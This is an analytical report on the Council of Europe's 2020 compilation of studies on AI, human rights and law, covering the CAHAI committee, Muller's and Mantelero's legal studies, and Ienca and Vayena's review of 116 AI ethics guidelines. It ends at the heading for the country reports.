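# "Towards Regulation of AI Systems": the Council of Europe's 2020 compilation of studies on AI, human rights and law

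## What the publication is and how it came about

*Towards Regulation of AI Systems*, by Ben-Israel, Cerdio and colleagues (2020), is a collection of studies on artificial intelligence (AI), human rights and law. The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based organisation of European states, published it in December 2020. Its staff compiled the collection for the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), where governments were working out whether a common legal framework for AI was feasible. It contains a report on the committee's progress, three studies by outside experts, and reports on AI in Israel, Japan and Mexico. CAHAI adopted its own Feasibility Study in the same week. The Council of Europe adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in May 2024, according to its *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)*.

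### The Council of Europe and its legal tools

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union and larger. In 2020 it had 47 member states, including every member of the European Union as well as Turkey, Azerbaijan and the Russian Federation. The Council of Europe's *Securing the Digital Future* now gives the number as 46. Member governments make its decisions in the Committee of Ministers. The Council's best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which every member state has signed and the European Court of Human Rights oversees. One of the compilation's expert studies examines how AI affects the rights in that treaty, and another relates the principles in AI ethics guidelines to those rights.

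The project depends on a distinction between binding instruments and soft law. A binding instrument is a treaty or other text that creates legal obligations for the states that accept it. Soft law consists of principles, guidelines and declarations that are meant to shape conduct but cannot be enforced in court. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who wrote the compilation's study of ethics guidelines, hold that soft law can have a practical influence on decisions comparable to that of binding rules.

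The Council of Europe makes both treaties, such as Convention 108 on data protection, and soft law. Its soft law includes a recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, which the Committee of Ministers adopted in April 2020 (Council of Europe, 2020). According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020), Jörg Polakiewicz, the organisation's director of legal advice, told CAHAI in July 2020 that recommendations address only member states, while states outside the organisation can join a convention. This probably helps to explain why a European body published chapters on Israel, Japan and Mexico, which were all observers at CAHAI and could in principle join a treaty.

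### From a conference in Helsinki to a committee

CAHAI grew out of a conference that Finland, then chairing the Committee of Ministers, held in Helsinki on 26 and 27 February 2019. The conclusions, in the Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019), were fairly cautious. They treated existing treaties, including the European Convention on Human Rights, as already applying to AI and did not call for a new one. They asked the Council of Europe to keep looking for gaps in the reach and enforcement of existing rules, and to assess from those gaps whether further measures were needed.

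The member states' foreign ministers met in Helsinki on 17 May and agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it might contain, according to the Council of Europe's *Foreign ministers legal framework for artificial intelligence is a priority*. On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers gave that job to CAHAI.

The Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019) sets out the committee's mandate, which ran until 31 December 2021. CAHAI had to complete a feasibility study and produce "potential elements" of a legal framework for the development, design and application of AI. It had to consult widely on both and start from the organisation's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The mandate did not include negotiating a treaty, and it left open whether the framework should be binding.

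The small budget for 2020 and 2021 provided one and a half staff posts and about €114,000 a year for meetings.

Each member government had one vote in CAHAI. Everyone else could attend and speak without voting. By April 2021, according to the Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2021), the committee brought together 129 participants:

- 47 member states
- 6 observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States)
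- 24 of the Council of Europe's own bodies and committees
- 9 international organisations, such as UNESCO and the European Commission
- 26 internet companies and trade associations, Apple, Google, Facebook and Microsoft among them
- 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations, including Access Now and Human Rights Watch

These are counts of states and organisations. The number of people was higher, with more than 200 joining the online plenary in December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). Industry had more seats than civil society and academia, which may have given it more influence in debate but not in votes.

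At its first plenary, on 18 to 20 November 2019, CAHAI elected Gregor Strojin of Slovenia as chair and Peggy Valcke of Belgium as vice-chair. It also decided to start with "mappings", or organised surveys of what already existed. The Council of Europe's *Abriged Meeting Report* (2019) shows that members wanted these before they discussed what a framework should look like. One mapping was to cover the risks and opportunities of AI for human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and others were to cover soft law and the legally binding instruments that already applied. CAHAI commissioned independent experts for this work, and their three studies, one for each mapping, make up most of the compilation.

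The pandemic forced CAHAI to cancel its March 2020 plenary. Members consulted in writing instead and agreed to divide the work among three working groups, each with up to 20 experts from member states, plus any participants and observers who wanted to contribute.

The Policy Development Group, which began in July 2020, worked on the Feasibility Study and on identifying high-risk uses of AI. The Consultations and Outreach Group prepared the consultation of outside stakeholders planned for 2021. The Legal Frameworks Group was to start in January 2021 and propose provisions for a legal framework, with draft legal instruments if appropriate. Governments also argued over the size of the Bureau, the small group that steered the committee between plenaries. The Russian Federation proposed enlarging it from seven members to thirteen, with the new members covering their own expenses. Germany and Spain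 were among the supporters, Andorra objected, and the Bureau ended up with nine members.

### The progress report

CAHAI was due to submit a progress report to the Committee of Ministers by 31 May 2020. The pandemic delayed the report, and the final version, which opens the volume by Ben-Israel and colleagues, is dated 23 September 2020.

In its main message, CAHAI gives its preliminary view that a "horizontal" framework, meaning one set of rules for AI across all sectors, is worth pursuing. Until then, the Council of Europe had worked mostly "vertically", with separate texts for fields such as justice or data protection. CAHAI reasoned that existing laws mostly predate current AI applications and so deal poorly with the problems these raise, and that AI already significantly affects rights protected by the European Convention on Human Rights. As a recent example, it cited the pandemic, when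 some authorities used facial recognition, location tracking and drones to enforce lockdowns.

The proposal did not yet settle what form a framework would take. It might consolidate existing standards or add new ones. It might rest on impact assessments, which are structured checks of how an AI system may affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, carried out before and during its use. CAHAI also wanted to examine certification of AI systems, "sandboxes" in which regulators let a company test a technology under supervision, and a kind of Hippocratic Oath for AI professionals. Sector-specific rules would remain necessary in any case.

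This preliminary view deserves little weight on its own, because the committee was reporting on its own work to the body that had set it up, and asked in the same document to continue. The report asserts that existing law has limits without working through them treaty by treaty. CAHAI had approved a first text by written procedure before the July plenary, where the experts presented their studies, and afterwards agreed to update it with that meeting's decisions and new timetable. The case for a horizontal framework therefore probably took shape before the full committee had debated the evidence. Governments also disagreed about where it should lead. At the July plenary, Belgium's representative saw real added value in a binding framework, while Japan's representative advised against binding rules, saying they could create a hostile market and leave countries behind.

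The report ends by inviting member and observer states to make voluntary contributions to CAHAI's work. CAHAI's budget covered plenary and Bureau meetings and some working group meetings, and CAHAI could not fully recover the costs of the cancelled March plenary. Nothing remained for broader consultations, additional high-level experts or publicity.

Japan paid for the compilation with a contribution of this kind. There is no obvious sign that Japan's position on binding rules influenced the content, since one of the studies, by Alessandro Mantelero, recommends a binding instrument.

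### The parts of the compilation

Jan Kleijssen and Claudia Luciani, two directors at the Council of Europe, wrote the opening words. The rest of the compilation has an international part, with the progress report and the expert studies, and a national part, with the country reports. The title page lists ten authors.

| Part | Authors | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Progress report | CAHAI | The committee's account of its own work, with references to an internal survey |
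| Impact of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Catelijne Muller | Legal analysis, mainly of rights in the European Convention on Human Rights and the European Social Charter |
| AI ethics guidelines | Marcello Ienca, Effy Vayena | Review of 116 soft law documents |
| Legally binding instruments | Alessandro Mantelero | Legal analysis of existing international instruments |
| Israel | Isaac Ben-Israel, Eviatar Matania, Leehe Friedman | Country description, drawing largely on a national expert report |
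| Japan | Arisa Ema, Hideaki Shiroyama | Country description, mostly of discussions up to 2018 |
| Mexico | Jorge Cerdio | Country description of AI uses and the rules around them |

These kinds of evidence have to be checked in different ways. Ienca and Vayena report where they searched and which documents they included, so another team could repeat the search and compare results. Muller and Mantelero make legal arguments that depend on which rights and treaties they judged relevant and how they interpreted them. A sceptical reader has to test their reasoning, since there is no dataset to reanalyse. Mantelero's study runs to nearly 60 pages with its annexes, longer than the other two expert studies combined. The country reports give insiders' accounts of policies and applications, but they follow no common template, so it is hard to compare countries.

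The experts finalised their studies in June 2020. Ienca and Vayena's is dated 15 June and Muller's 24 June. All of them presented their findings to CAHAI at the plenary of 6 to 8 July. The compilation appeared online during the next plenary, which opened on 15 December 2020, when the studies were about six months old. Readers searching for it may be confused, because the Council of Europe announced it as "Towards the Regulation of AI Systems", and the title page of the volume, which was not copy-edited, misspells Ienca's first name as "Marcelo".

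### Two likely misreadings

The publication is a compilation of studies on AI, human rights and law. It reprints no AI laws, though its title and the word "compilation" on the cover could suggest that it does, and it creates no obligations. Mantelero lists legal instruments in an annex as material for analysis.

The compilation is not a statement of Council of Europe policy. According to the disclaimer, the views are the authors' responsibility and "do not necessarily reflect the official line of the Council of Europe". The progress report is a partial exception, because CAHAI adopted it as a committee, which it did not do with the expert studies. Muller's institute, ALLAI, announced in *The Council of Europe report* that her study would serve as a basis for a possible binding instrument. In July, CAHAI made a more modest decision. It took note of the studies and concluded that the Policy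 Development Group should take their elements into account when drafting the Feasibility Study.

The compilation's country chapters cover Israel, Japan and Mexico, which were all observers. It has no chapter on how member states such as France, Germany or the United Kingdom approached AI in 2020. CAHAI gathered information on its members' policies separately, through an online consultation between November 2019 and February 2020. Observer organisations, partner companies and other Council of Europe bodies also replied. The secretariat analysed the answers in a working document, presented it to the July plenary and then reopened the questionnaire until 31 August.

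That analysis of national policies was still unfinished when the compilation came out. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on the December plenary gives a deadline of 17 January 2021 for further comments. The agenda marks the document as restricted, so readers of the compilation could not consult it. It also lists the document among the background papers for two chapters of the Feasibility Study, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on existing instruments.

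## The legal studies of threatened rights and existing treaties

In the volume by Ben-Israel and colleagues, Catelijne Muller examined which human rights AI threatens. Mantelero (2020), in *Analysis of the International legally binding instruments*, examined which existing treaties could guide AI regulation. Both thought a new treaty could be useful. Muller thought existing rights might fall short and drew up possible bans and new rights in case they did. Mantelero found the principles in existing treaties largely sound and wanted to restate them for AI.

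### The rights Muller considers at risk

Muller takes the rights she examines from the European Convention on Human Rights, its protocols and the European Social Charter, the Council of Europe's treaty on social and economic rights. She groups them into four families and also considers democracy and the rule of law.

| Area | Main provisions | One of Muller's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human dignity | Convention, Articles 5 to 8: liberty, fair trial, no punishment without law, private life | Lawyers cannot see how an opaque system scored a defendant's risk of reoffending, which makes an appeal harder |
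| Freedom of the individual | Convention, Articles 10 and 11: expression and assembly | Protesters in Hong Kong wore masks to avoid facial recognition |
| Equality, non-discrimination and solidarity | Convention, Article 14 and Protocol 12 | Amazon's recruitment software favoured men because it had learned from the profiles of successful employees, who happened to be men |
| Social and economic rights | Social Charter, Articles 2, 3, 5 and 20: working conditions, organising, equal treatment at work | Workers under constant monitoring may hesitate to organise |
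| Democracy | No single provision | Campaigns can send different messages to different voters without public scrutiny |
| Rule of law | No single provision | Private systems decide which posts count as illegal hate speech, formerly a matter for courts |

She analyses Article 8, the right to private life, in the most detail. Article 8 protects psychological integrity, identity and autonomy as well as personal data, which is the focus of debates about AI and privacy. A facial recognition system can therefore intrude on private life even if it deletes every image immediately, because people under surveillance may adapt their behaviour.

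Muller therefore identifies a gap in the European Union's data protection law, which defines biometric data as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Software that looks for emotions in a job applicant's face does not need to identify anyone, so it may fall outside the definition. She also doubts that such software works. Citing a 2019 review by Barrett and colleagues, she says there is no sound evidence that a system can read inner emotions from a person's face, gait or tone of voice.

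### Muller's two stages

The first stage is limited to existing rights. Many developers and users of AI seem unaware that their systems affect human rights, so Muller suggests restating those rights in the context of AI, possibly in a framework convention. Because people cannot challenge a system they do not know about, she also wants a duty to disclose the use of AI that can affect rights, with a public register listing each system's risk class and transparency requirements. Developers and users could also have a legal duty to assess a system's impact on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to account for the design decisions that follow.

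Companies are a harder problem. States must protect people against abuses by others, but a few large firms build most AI systems and run the platforms where those systems operate. Muller raises the idea of legally requiring private actors to comply with human rights and to provide access to justice when they don't. She leaves open whether states should accept the power of AI companies and make them use it responsibly, or try to take some of it back.

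The second stage applies if existing rights fail to protect people adequately or in time. Governments would then pause and ask what Muller calls "question zero", which is whether society wants to allow a particular system or use at all, and on what conditions. One possible answer is a red line, meaning a ban, a moratorium or strict conditions. She lists six candidates:

- indiscriminate facial recognition and other biometric recognition, by states or companies
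- mass surveillance using AI
- tracking, profiling, scoring and nudging people through biometric and behaviour recognition
- social scoring
- covert AI systems and deep fakes
- human-AI interfaces

Even these could have exceptions, for instance for national security or medical treatment, if the use were necessary, proportionate and evidence-based.

The list is a starting point for debate and would not work as a draft law. Muller names factors that should decide how strict a rule is, such as the severity, scale and likelihood of harm, but does not apply them to each of the six entries. She also does not define "human-AI interfaces", which, read literally, would include every chatbot.

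Another answer to question zero is to adapt existing rights or create new ones. Muller suggests, among others, a right to human autonomy and oversight over AI, a right to an explanation of AI outcomes even when the system processes no personal data, and a separate right to physical, psychological and moral integrity.

### Mantelero's three steps

Mantelero starts with the treaties. None of them mentions AI, because governments wrote them before the current wave of the technology, so he cannot simply collect AI rules and compare them. He works in three steps:

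1. **Mapping.** He identifies the binding instruments that apply in a field and the principles they contain.
2. **Contextualisation.** He restates each principle so that it fits AI in that field, using soft law for detail.
3. **Harmonisation.** He compares the fields to find principles that could form the common core of an AI treaty.

The four fields are data protection, health, democracy and justice. The first two each have a dedicated treaty. Data protection has Convention 108+, the modernised version of the Council of Europe's 1981 convention on the subject. Health has the Oviedo Convention on human rights and biomedicine, which Mantelero describes as the only multilateral binding instrument devoted entirely to that field.

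The Oviedo Convention shows how contextualisation works. Article 3 concerns equitable access to health care, and Mantelero extends it to equitable access to the benefits of AI. He also extends Article 11's ban on discrimination to cover discrimination based on predictions about a person's future health. He derives eight principles from the convention, some of them useful well beyond medicine.

For data protection, Mantelero formulates 17 principles, several of them already worded like treaty provisions. One would give people a right to learn the reasoning behind an AI-based decision applied to them. The principles draw less on Convention 108+ than the study's title suggests. Only three cite it in their notes, and most rest on soft law, above all the Council of Europe's 2019 guidelines on AI and data protection, for which he had written a preliminary study. This weakens the claim that the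 principles follow from obligations states had already accepted, though it doesn't make them wrong.

Democracy and justice have no comparable treaty, so Mantelero works from general human rights instruments and his results are less detailed. On democracy, he says public bodies should first ask whether they need an AI solution at all, which is close to Muller's question zero. On justice, he separates routine decisions that apply standard procedures to facts from decisions that require judges to weigh values. He thinks AI could help with the routine decisions, under human oversight, but is much more sceptical about using it for the others.

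### The survey of Council of Europe units

Between 12 and 28 February 2020, before the field-by-field analysis, Mantelero surveyed the Council of Europe's own units, which work on subjects from cybercrime to elections. Open-ended questions asked for the treaties and soft law relevant to each unit, the AI applications affecting its work, the principles that should guide AI, and any that were missing. He then grouped the answers and counted how often each principle appeared:

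| Principle | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | 15 |
| Pluralism, diversity and inclusion | 13 |
| Privacy, including data protection | 11 |
| Transparency | 9 |
| Equality | 8 |
| Fair trial and access to justice | 7 |
| Human control | 7 |

Accountability had only three mentions. Mantelero concludes that the top three principles will be the main focus of future AI regulation.

He admits that the categories partly overlap and that some units answered in far more detail than others. In the annex of raw answers, the same block of nine principles, including the independence of judges, appears under both "Justice sector" and "Democracy and participation". Units may have copied from each other or from a shared example, in which case the counts are not fully independent. The survey is a useful record of what Council of Europe staff considered important in early 2020, but weak evidence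 of which harms were most common.

### Why harmonisation was only partial

In the third step, Mantelero found that the four fields share only a few principles: the primacy of the human being, individual self-determination, non-discrimination and human oversight. Some others, such as the independence of judges, belong to one field. Transparency appears in all four, but its meaning varies among them.

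In health and data protection, transparency mostly serves the individual. Patients need to know what a system does and what risks it carries to decide about treatment. In data protection, transparency also helps control the power of those who hold data. In democracy, it protects the public. If a city uses AI to select which proposals citizens see on a participation platform, everyone has an interest in knowing how it selects them. In justice, defendants need access to how a system that influences the verdict works, because the prosecution may otherwise have an unfair advantage. But full disclosure of a crime prediction tool could defeat its purpose, so Mantelero would accept audits by independent authorities instead.

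A treaty article that only required AI to be transparent would settle none of this. Mantelero therefore proposes a binding instrument with general provisions on common principles and specific provisions for particular fields. Non-binding sectoral instruments would add detailed rules that governments could update more easily as the technology changes. The reasoning supports this structure well, but a sceptic could accept all of it and still prefer a separate treaty for each field.

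### Predictive policing in both studies

Predictive policing is the use of data to forecast crime. Muller objects to it under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects people against arbitrary arrest. An arrest normally requires reasonable suspicion that the particular person has committed an offence. A predictive system looks for correlations instead. It may flag a man because of his address, his debts and his friends' behaviour, which show only that he resembles people in earlier cases. Often nobody outside the company that makes the system knows which characteristics it used or how much weight each had.

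Mantelero separates forecasts of where and when crime will happen from forecasts of who will commit it. His main concern about the first kind is discrimination. If police have patrolled a neighbourhood heavily, their records will contain more crime from there, and the system may send them back. This can stigmatise its residents.

Making predictions about individuals creates a sharper conflict with rights. Besides the risk of discrimination, it can affect the presumption of innocence, procedural fairness and private life. Mantelero thinks better safeguards could partly address the discrimination, but he sees no easy answer to the other conflicts and finds too little evidence of benefits that would outweigh them.

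The two arguments are compatible. Muller's argument applies directly to a list of suspects but much less to a map, because a map doesn't identify anyone as a suspect. The argument becomes relevant again if an officer stops someone mainly for being in a flagged street.

The European Union's AI Act later set a similar limit. It bans assessments of a person's risk of offending that rest solely on profiling or personality assessment, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* exclude place-based prediction from the ban, along with systems that support a human assessment of objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" could allow tools that combine profiling with other information, but Muller's objection would still apply to the profiling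 part.

### What legal analysis can establish

Showing that AI affects a right is only the first step towards showing a violation. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026) sets out the questions the European Court of Human Rights asks in freedom of expression cases: whether there was an interference, and whether it was lawful, had a legitimate aim and was necessary in a democratic society. Muller mostly answers the first question.

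The few court judgments she could cite in June 2020 show how much depends on the rest. A Dutch court found that a law allowing AI to predict benefit fraud violated Article 8. The High Court in Cardiff accepted that police facial recognition affected the same article, but considered its use proportionate and lawful. (The Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in August 2020.)

Neither study measures how often AI violates rights. That would require data such as how many people police stopped because of a prediction, how many of those stops were unjustified, and how the numbers compare with ordinary policing. Muller's examples show that some harms are real or plausible, and she acknowledges that nobody knows how much targeted political advertising influences voters. This evidence is probably enough to justify impact assessments, which are meant to find out whether a system causes harm. It gives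 weaker support for permanent bans, where the size of the harm and the value of the lost benefits matter more.

### New rights or restated ones

Muller and Mantelero disagree less than their proposals suggest. Muller's first stage is close to Mantelero's contextualisation. Mantelero also accepts that regulation may need to limit uses of AI that are inconsistent with human dignity, and he admits that gaps remain in democracy and justice.

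The main difference is over what an existing right already covers. Muller doesn't really show that current rights are too narrow, since she explains that Article 8 protects psychological and moral integrity and later proposes a separate right to the same thing. A new right might still be easier for people to notice and invoke, but she does not develop this practical argument. Her point about biometric data is stronger, though it identifies a gap in a data protection definition, which legislators could fix without creating a new human right.

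Mantelero's confident argument has a different weakness. He assumes at the start that human rights principles should underpin all AI, then concludes that the human rights framework is suitable for regulating it, without specifying what result would have counted against this conclusion. His case is most convincing in health and data protection, where detailed treaties exist, and weaker on political disinformation, where he says existing instruments contain no specific provisions.

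### Technical premises that have aged

Muller wrote that the AI of 2020 was narrow, with each system able to perform only very specific tasks, and that it lacked common sense. A system might recognise a cat, but it had no concept of a cat and could not use what it knew to identify a dog. Mantelero wrote that machine learning systems cannot perform legal reasoning because they only find patterns in legal data.

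The term "narrow" no longer describes the leading AI systems. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 US professors of contract law answered typical student questions and then judged pairs of answers without knowing which came from AI. They preferred answers from two Google systems to their colleagues' about 75% of the time. One of the systems was a general-purpose model with no special preparation for the course. The advantage was nearly as large for hypothetical cases, which require applying the law to new facts. However, the study tested short answers, and a judge has to deal with long files and conflicting evidence.

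AI has also done well in simulated judging. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a war crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while sympathy had some influence on the judges. In a later experiment on which jurisdiction's law applies to a case, AI models applied the rules without mistakes, while human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. These results make Mantelero's unqualified claim that such systems cannot reason legally hard to defend, at least if performance is the test.

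His more specific doubts have held up better. Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on recent freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The model nearly always went through the Court's four steps, even without being told to, but its analysis of whether a restriction was proportionate tended to be shallow. It predicted the outcome correctly in 77 to 82% of cases, while always guessing "violation" would have been right in 77%.

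In one case, the Court accepted a Turkish prison's restriction on printouts and photocopies because staff could not reasonably check large amounts of them. The model missed this practical point, which resembles the unstated reasoning Mantelero expected language-based systems to miss. The sample was small, the model was not given the parties' arguments, and newer models may do better.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) also found that models were weak at writing judgments. They did satisfactorily on the knowledge test for Polish public procurement adjudicators, but none passed the written part. Mantelero had also warned that legal interpretation needs continual updates, and *PLawBench* (2026) found that GPT models sometimes cited repealed or outdated statutes. A system that looks up current law could avoid much of that problem.

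Several of the legal arguments do not depend on AI performing poorly. Muller's point about reasonable suspicion still applies, because even a more accurate correlation is not evidence of what a particular suspect did. That point would be weaker only for a system that assessed the actual evidence in a case. Mantelero's concern about judicial independence also still applies, because a government that chooses the courts' AI tools could influence decisions however good the tools are.

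Opacity also remains a problem. According to the University of Chicago Law School, Eric Posner, who co-authored the GPT-4o experiment, argued in an April 2026 lecture that the reasons an AI system gives for a decision may not be what produced it. Raina and colleagues could not inspect most of GPT-5.4's reasoning because OpenAI charges for it but does not disclose it, and a defendant trying to appeal would face the same obstacle.

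Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, goes further and argues that an AI judge would be undesirable even if it accurately predicted a good human judge's decisions, because its predictions would come from correlations in legal texts. This supports Mantelero's objection without assuming that AI judges perform poorly. It will persuade only readers who think courts owe people decisions that are both correct and made for the right reasons.

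The case for limiting AI to routine decisions has become less clear. Mantelero thought the risks of using it for other decisions were disproportionate to the benefits, which he saw largely as efficiency. If AI also applies some rules more consistently than judges do, equal treatment may be another benefit. But a system that follows precedent this strictly could slow the development of the law, which also concerned him.

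## The review of 116 ethics guidelines and the three country reports

In *AI Ethics Guidelines* (2020), Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 116 soft law documents on AI from ministries, companies, universities and campaign groups, whereas Muller and Mantelero worked mainly from treaties. Most of the documents named the same few principles but differed over what these meant and how to apply them. Ienca and Vayena concluded that guidelines are useful but cannot replace binding rules.

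### How they found the documents

There was no complete database of soft law on AI, so in February 2020 Ienca and Vayena started from four existing collections. One was an earlier review of 84 documents (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019). They then checked the websites of 45 leading AI companies listed by the trade magazine Datamation and searched the web for documents they had missed.

A document was eligible if it dealt with AI and set out a principle, guideline or similar commitment. It also had to be in one of the seven languages the researchers could read: English, German, French, Spanish, Dutch, Italian or Greek. They left out legislation, official technical standards, and academic and news articles.

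Ienca and Vayena also excluded documents from intergovernmental and supranational organisations, so their counts omit texts agreed between governments, such as the OECD's 2019 AI principles. They left out guidelines aimed directly at the public sector too, so the review covers little of the guidance written for police, courts and welfare offices, which feature in many of Muller's examples.

Government agencies issued 39 of the 116 documents, companies and their alliances 36, academic and research institutions 28, and non-governmental organisations 13. Almost 94% had appeared since 2016, with a peak in 2018. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for about 40%. No document came from an African or South American country.

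The choice of search languages probably explains only part of this imbalance. The search would have missed Brazilian guidelines written in Portuguese, but many official documents from the two continents are in Spanish, English or French. Japan's six documents are more likely to be an undercount, because the search did not include Japanese.

### How they counted the principles

The researchers read the documents and tagged passages with codes such as "explainability" or "redress". They then sorted the codes into the 11 principles that Jobin and colleagues had used. Two reviewers coded independently, but the study does not report how often they agreed.

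Because there was so much text, the researchers added an automated search. For each principle, they joined all the codes into one search pattern and translated it into five other languages, but not Greek. A principle counted as present if the pattern matched anywhere in a document. The comparison of principles between regions uses this search, but it is unclear from the study how far the search also affected the overall totals.

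| Principle | Documents (of 116) | What the documents mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 101 | Algorithms that experts can understand, or openness about how organisations use AI |
| Justice and fairness | 97 | Technical standards against bias, or rights of appeal and public oversight |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 84 | Avoiding harm at all costs, or weighing risks against benefits |
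| Responsibility | 79 | Developers, designers or the whole industry answer for AI; some raise the idea of AI itself doing so |
| Privacy | 74 | Mostly general statements, with no agreement on whether AI creates new problems |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 58 | Benefits for customers, or for everyone |
| Freedom and autonomy | 48 | Freedom to decide for oneself, or freedom from manipulation and surveillance |
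| Trust | 41 | Building public trust, or warning against too much of it |
| Sustainability | 20 | Protecting the environment, or dealing with job losses |
| Dignity | 20 | Something humans have and robots do not, without a definition |
| Solidarity | 10 | Mostly a stronger safety net for workers |

One match is very weak evidence that a document endorses a principle. The codes for transparency include "communication" and "showing", and those for non-maleficence include "security". The automated search could therefore count a company that promised its customers secure communication under both principles, even if it hadn't committed to either. The search also doesn't distinguish between sentences that endorse a principle and sentences that criticise it.

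The number of codes also varies. Justice and fairness has 17 and dignity has one, which gives justice many more chances to match. This can't fully explain the ranking, because privacy has only a few codes and was still found in 74 documents, but it makes the low figures for dignity and solidarity harder to interpret. Ienca and Vayena call these principles underrepresented, which requires some standard of how often they ought to appear.

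The larger problem is that Ienca and Vayena did not check whether the organisations followed their own guidelines, or whether anyone could complain if they did not. The figure of 101 therefore shows that by 2020 a document on AI ethics was expected to mention transparency, but not that 101 organisations had become more open. The compilation also does not list the 116 documents, so another team could not check a particular count.

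A later review supports the basic pattern. Its researchers analysed 200 documents from 37 countries, according to their summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Ienca and Vayena's documents came from 28 countries. Architecture & Governance's *Researchers Measure Global Consensus Over the Ethical Use of AI* adds that the later review's documents dated from 2014 to 2022 and that the team looked for material from Asia, Latin America and Africa. The five most common principles in that review were transparency, security, justice, privacy and accountability. This nearly matches Ienca and Vayena's list, since they count security under non-maleficence and accountability under responsibility. The two collections probably overlap, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

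### Shared words, different meanings

The review's central finding is that guidelines use these words to mean different things, most clearly in the case of transparency. Private companies tended to treat it as a technical problem, to be solved by explaining how a model reached its output. Data protection authorities and other government bodies put more weight on audits. Governments and non-governmental organisations also more often asked for openness about people and institutions, for example by telling those affected what happens to their data, or by banning conflicts of interest between AI developers and the bodies that oversee them. A bank could meet the companies' idea of transparency by publishing a technical explanation of its credit model, without telling applicants what happens to their data.

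Some principles also conflict. Reducing bias may require larger and more diverse datasets, while respecting privacy and autonomy means giving people more control over their data, including the power to withhold it. The guidelines mostly did not specify which principle should take priority or who should decide.

This finding is more informative than the counts, but Ienca and Vayena do not report how many documents take each view, so "sharp disagreement" is their judgement and a reader can't measure it. Some of the disagreement may be a difference in emphasis. They list five ways of promoting fairness, from technical standards to rights of appeal, and say that these are not mutually exclusive, so an organisation that writes only about technical standards has not necessarily rejected appeals. The conflict between diverse data and personal control is better evidence of real disagreement, because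 a developer often can't fully satisfy both.

The findings and the discussion also contradict each other. In the findings, private companies favour technical fixes for both transparency and fairness, while public bodies prefer oversight and legal remedies. In the discussion, "public actors" put technical solutions ahead of mandatory regulation. "Public" is probably a slip for "private", since two detailed passages contradict it, but the sentence appears in both the June version and the compilation. A reader who relied on the discussion alone would get the wrong idea of who resists regulation.

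The second contradiction is minor. Slightly more than one in three documents call for trust according to the findings, but less than a third according to the discussion. The findings are right, since 41 of the 116 documents is 35%.

### The regional comparison

Ienca and Vayena also found that 62 documents, just over half, explicitly state that AI should promote human rights or not violate them. They concluded that organisations in Council of Europe member states address human rights more often than those elsewhere.

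| Where the issuer is based | Documents | Mention human rights | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member states | 53.5 | 31 | 57.9% |
| Everywhere else | 62.5 | 31 | 49.6% |
| of which observer states | 37.5 | 14 | 37.3% |
| of which neither | 25 | 17 | 68.0% |

(The halves presumably come from documents with issuers in two countries.)

The gap between member states and everywhere else is about eight percentage points. If the 116 documents are a random sample of a larger body of guidelines, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time even with no real difference between the regions. If they are the complete set, the gap is real but describes only these documents, and adding a few more could remove it.

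The breakdown weakens the conclusion further, because the group that is neither member nor observer has the highest share. The countries named in that group account for only 11 of its 25 documents. The other 14 seem to include the 13 documents that came from international organisations or had no identifiable country, and international organisations may be especially likely to write about human rights.

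Member states score well above observer states, a gap that would arise by chance only about one time in twenty. But the United States issued 29.5 of the 37.5 observer documents, so the comparison is mostly between Europe and the United States.

Ienca and Vayena also say that member states are well placed to steer international AI governance towards human rights. That may be true because those states already have a convention and a court, but the document counts provide very little support for the claim.

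### Whether soft law is enough

Ienca and Vayena give several reasons why guidelines are no substitute for "mandatory governance". The documents differ on what their principles require, and nearly half do not call for the protection of human rights. Private companies also have a conflict of interest and may promote self-regulation to avoid binding rules.

Ienca and Vayena draw the last reason not from the 116 documents but from a remark by Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Union's expert group on AI, that industry shapes much of the debate on AI ethics. The worry is plausible, but testing it would require evidence about conduct, such as whether companies with guidelines behave differently from similar companies without them, or whether they lobby against legislation. The review also doesn't test the claim that soft law has practical influence, which would require the same kind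 of evidence.

The disagreement over meaning supports the more modest conclusion that the guidelines of 2020 could not serve as a common standard. Law can be vague too, as with "private life" in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, but a court can decide what that term covers in a particular case, and the state has to accept the decision. No one has that authority over a company's promise to be fair. The argument for binding rules is therefore strongest as an argument for regulators and courts, and a treaty that only repeated the five most popular principles would not achieve much.

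Ienca and Vayena are more optimistic about those five because they expect wide acceptance among public and private bodies to make compliance more likely. But their findings suggest that companies may accept "transparency" easily because they can choose what it means.

### The country reports

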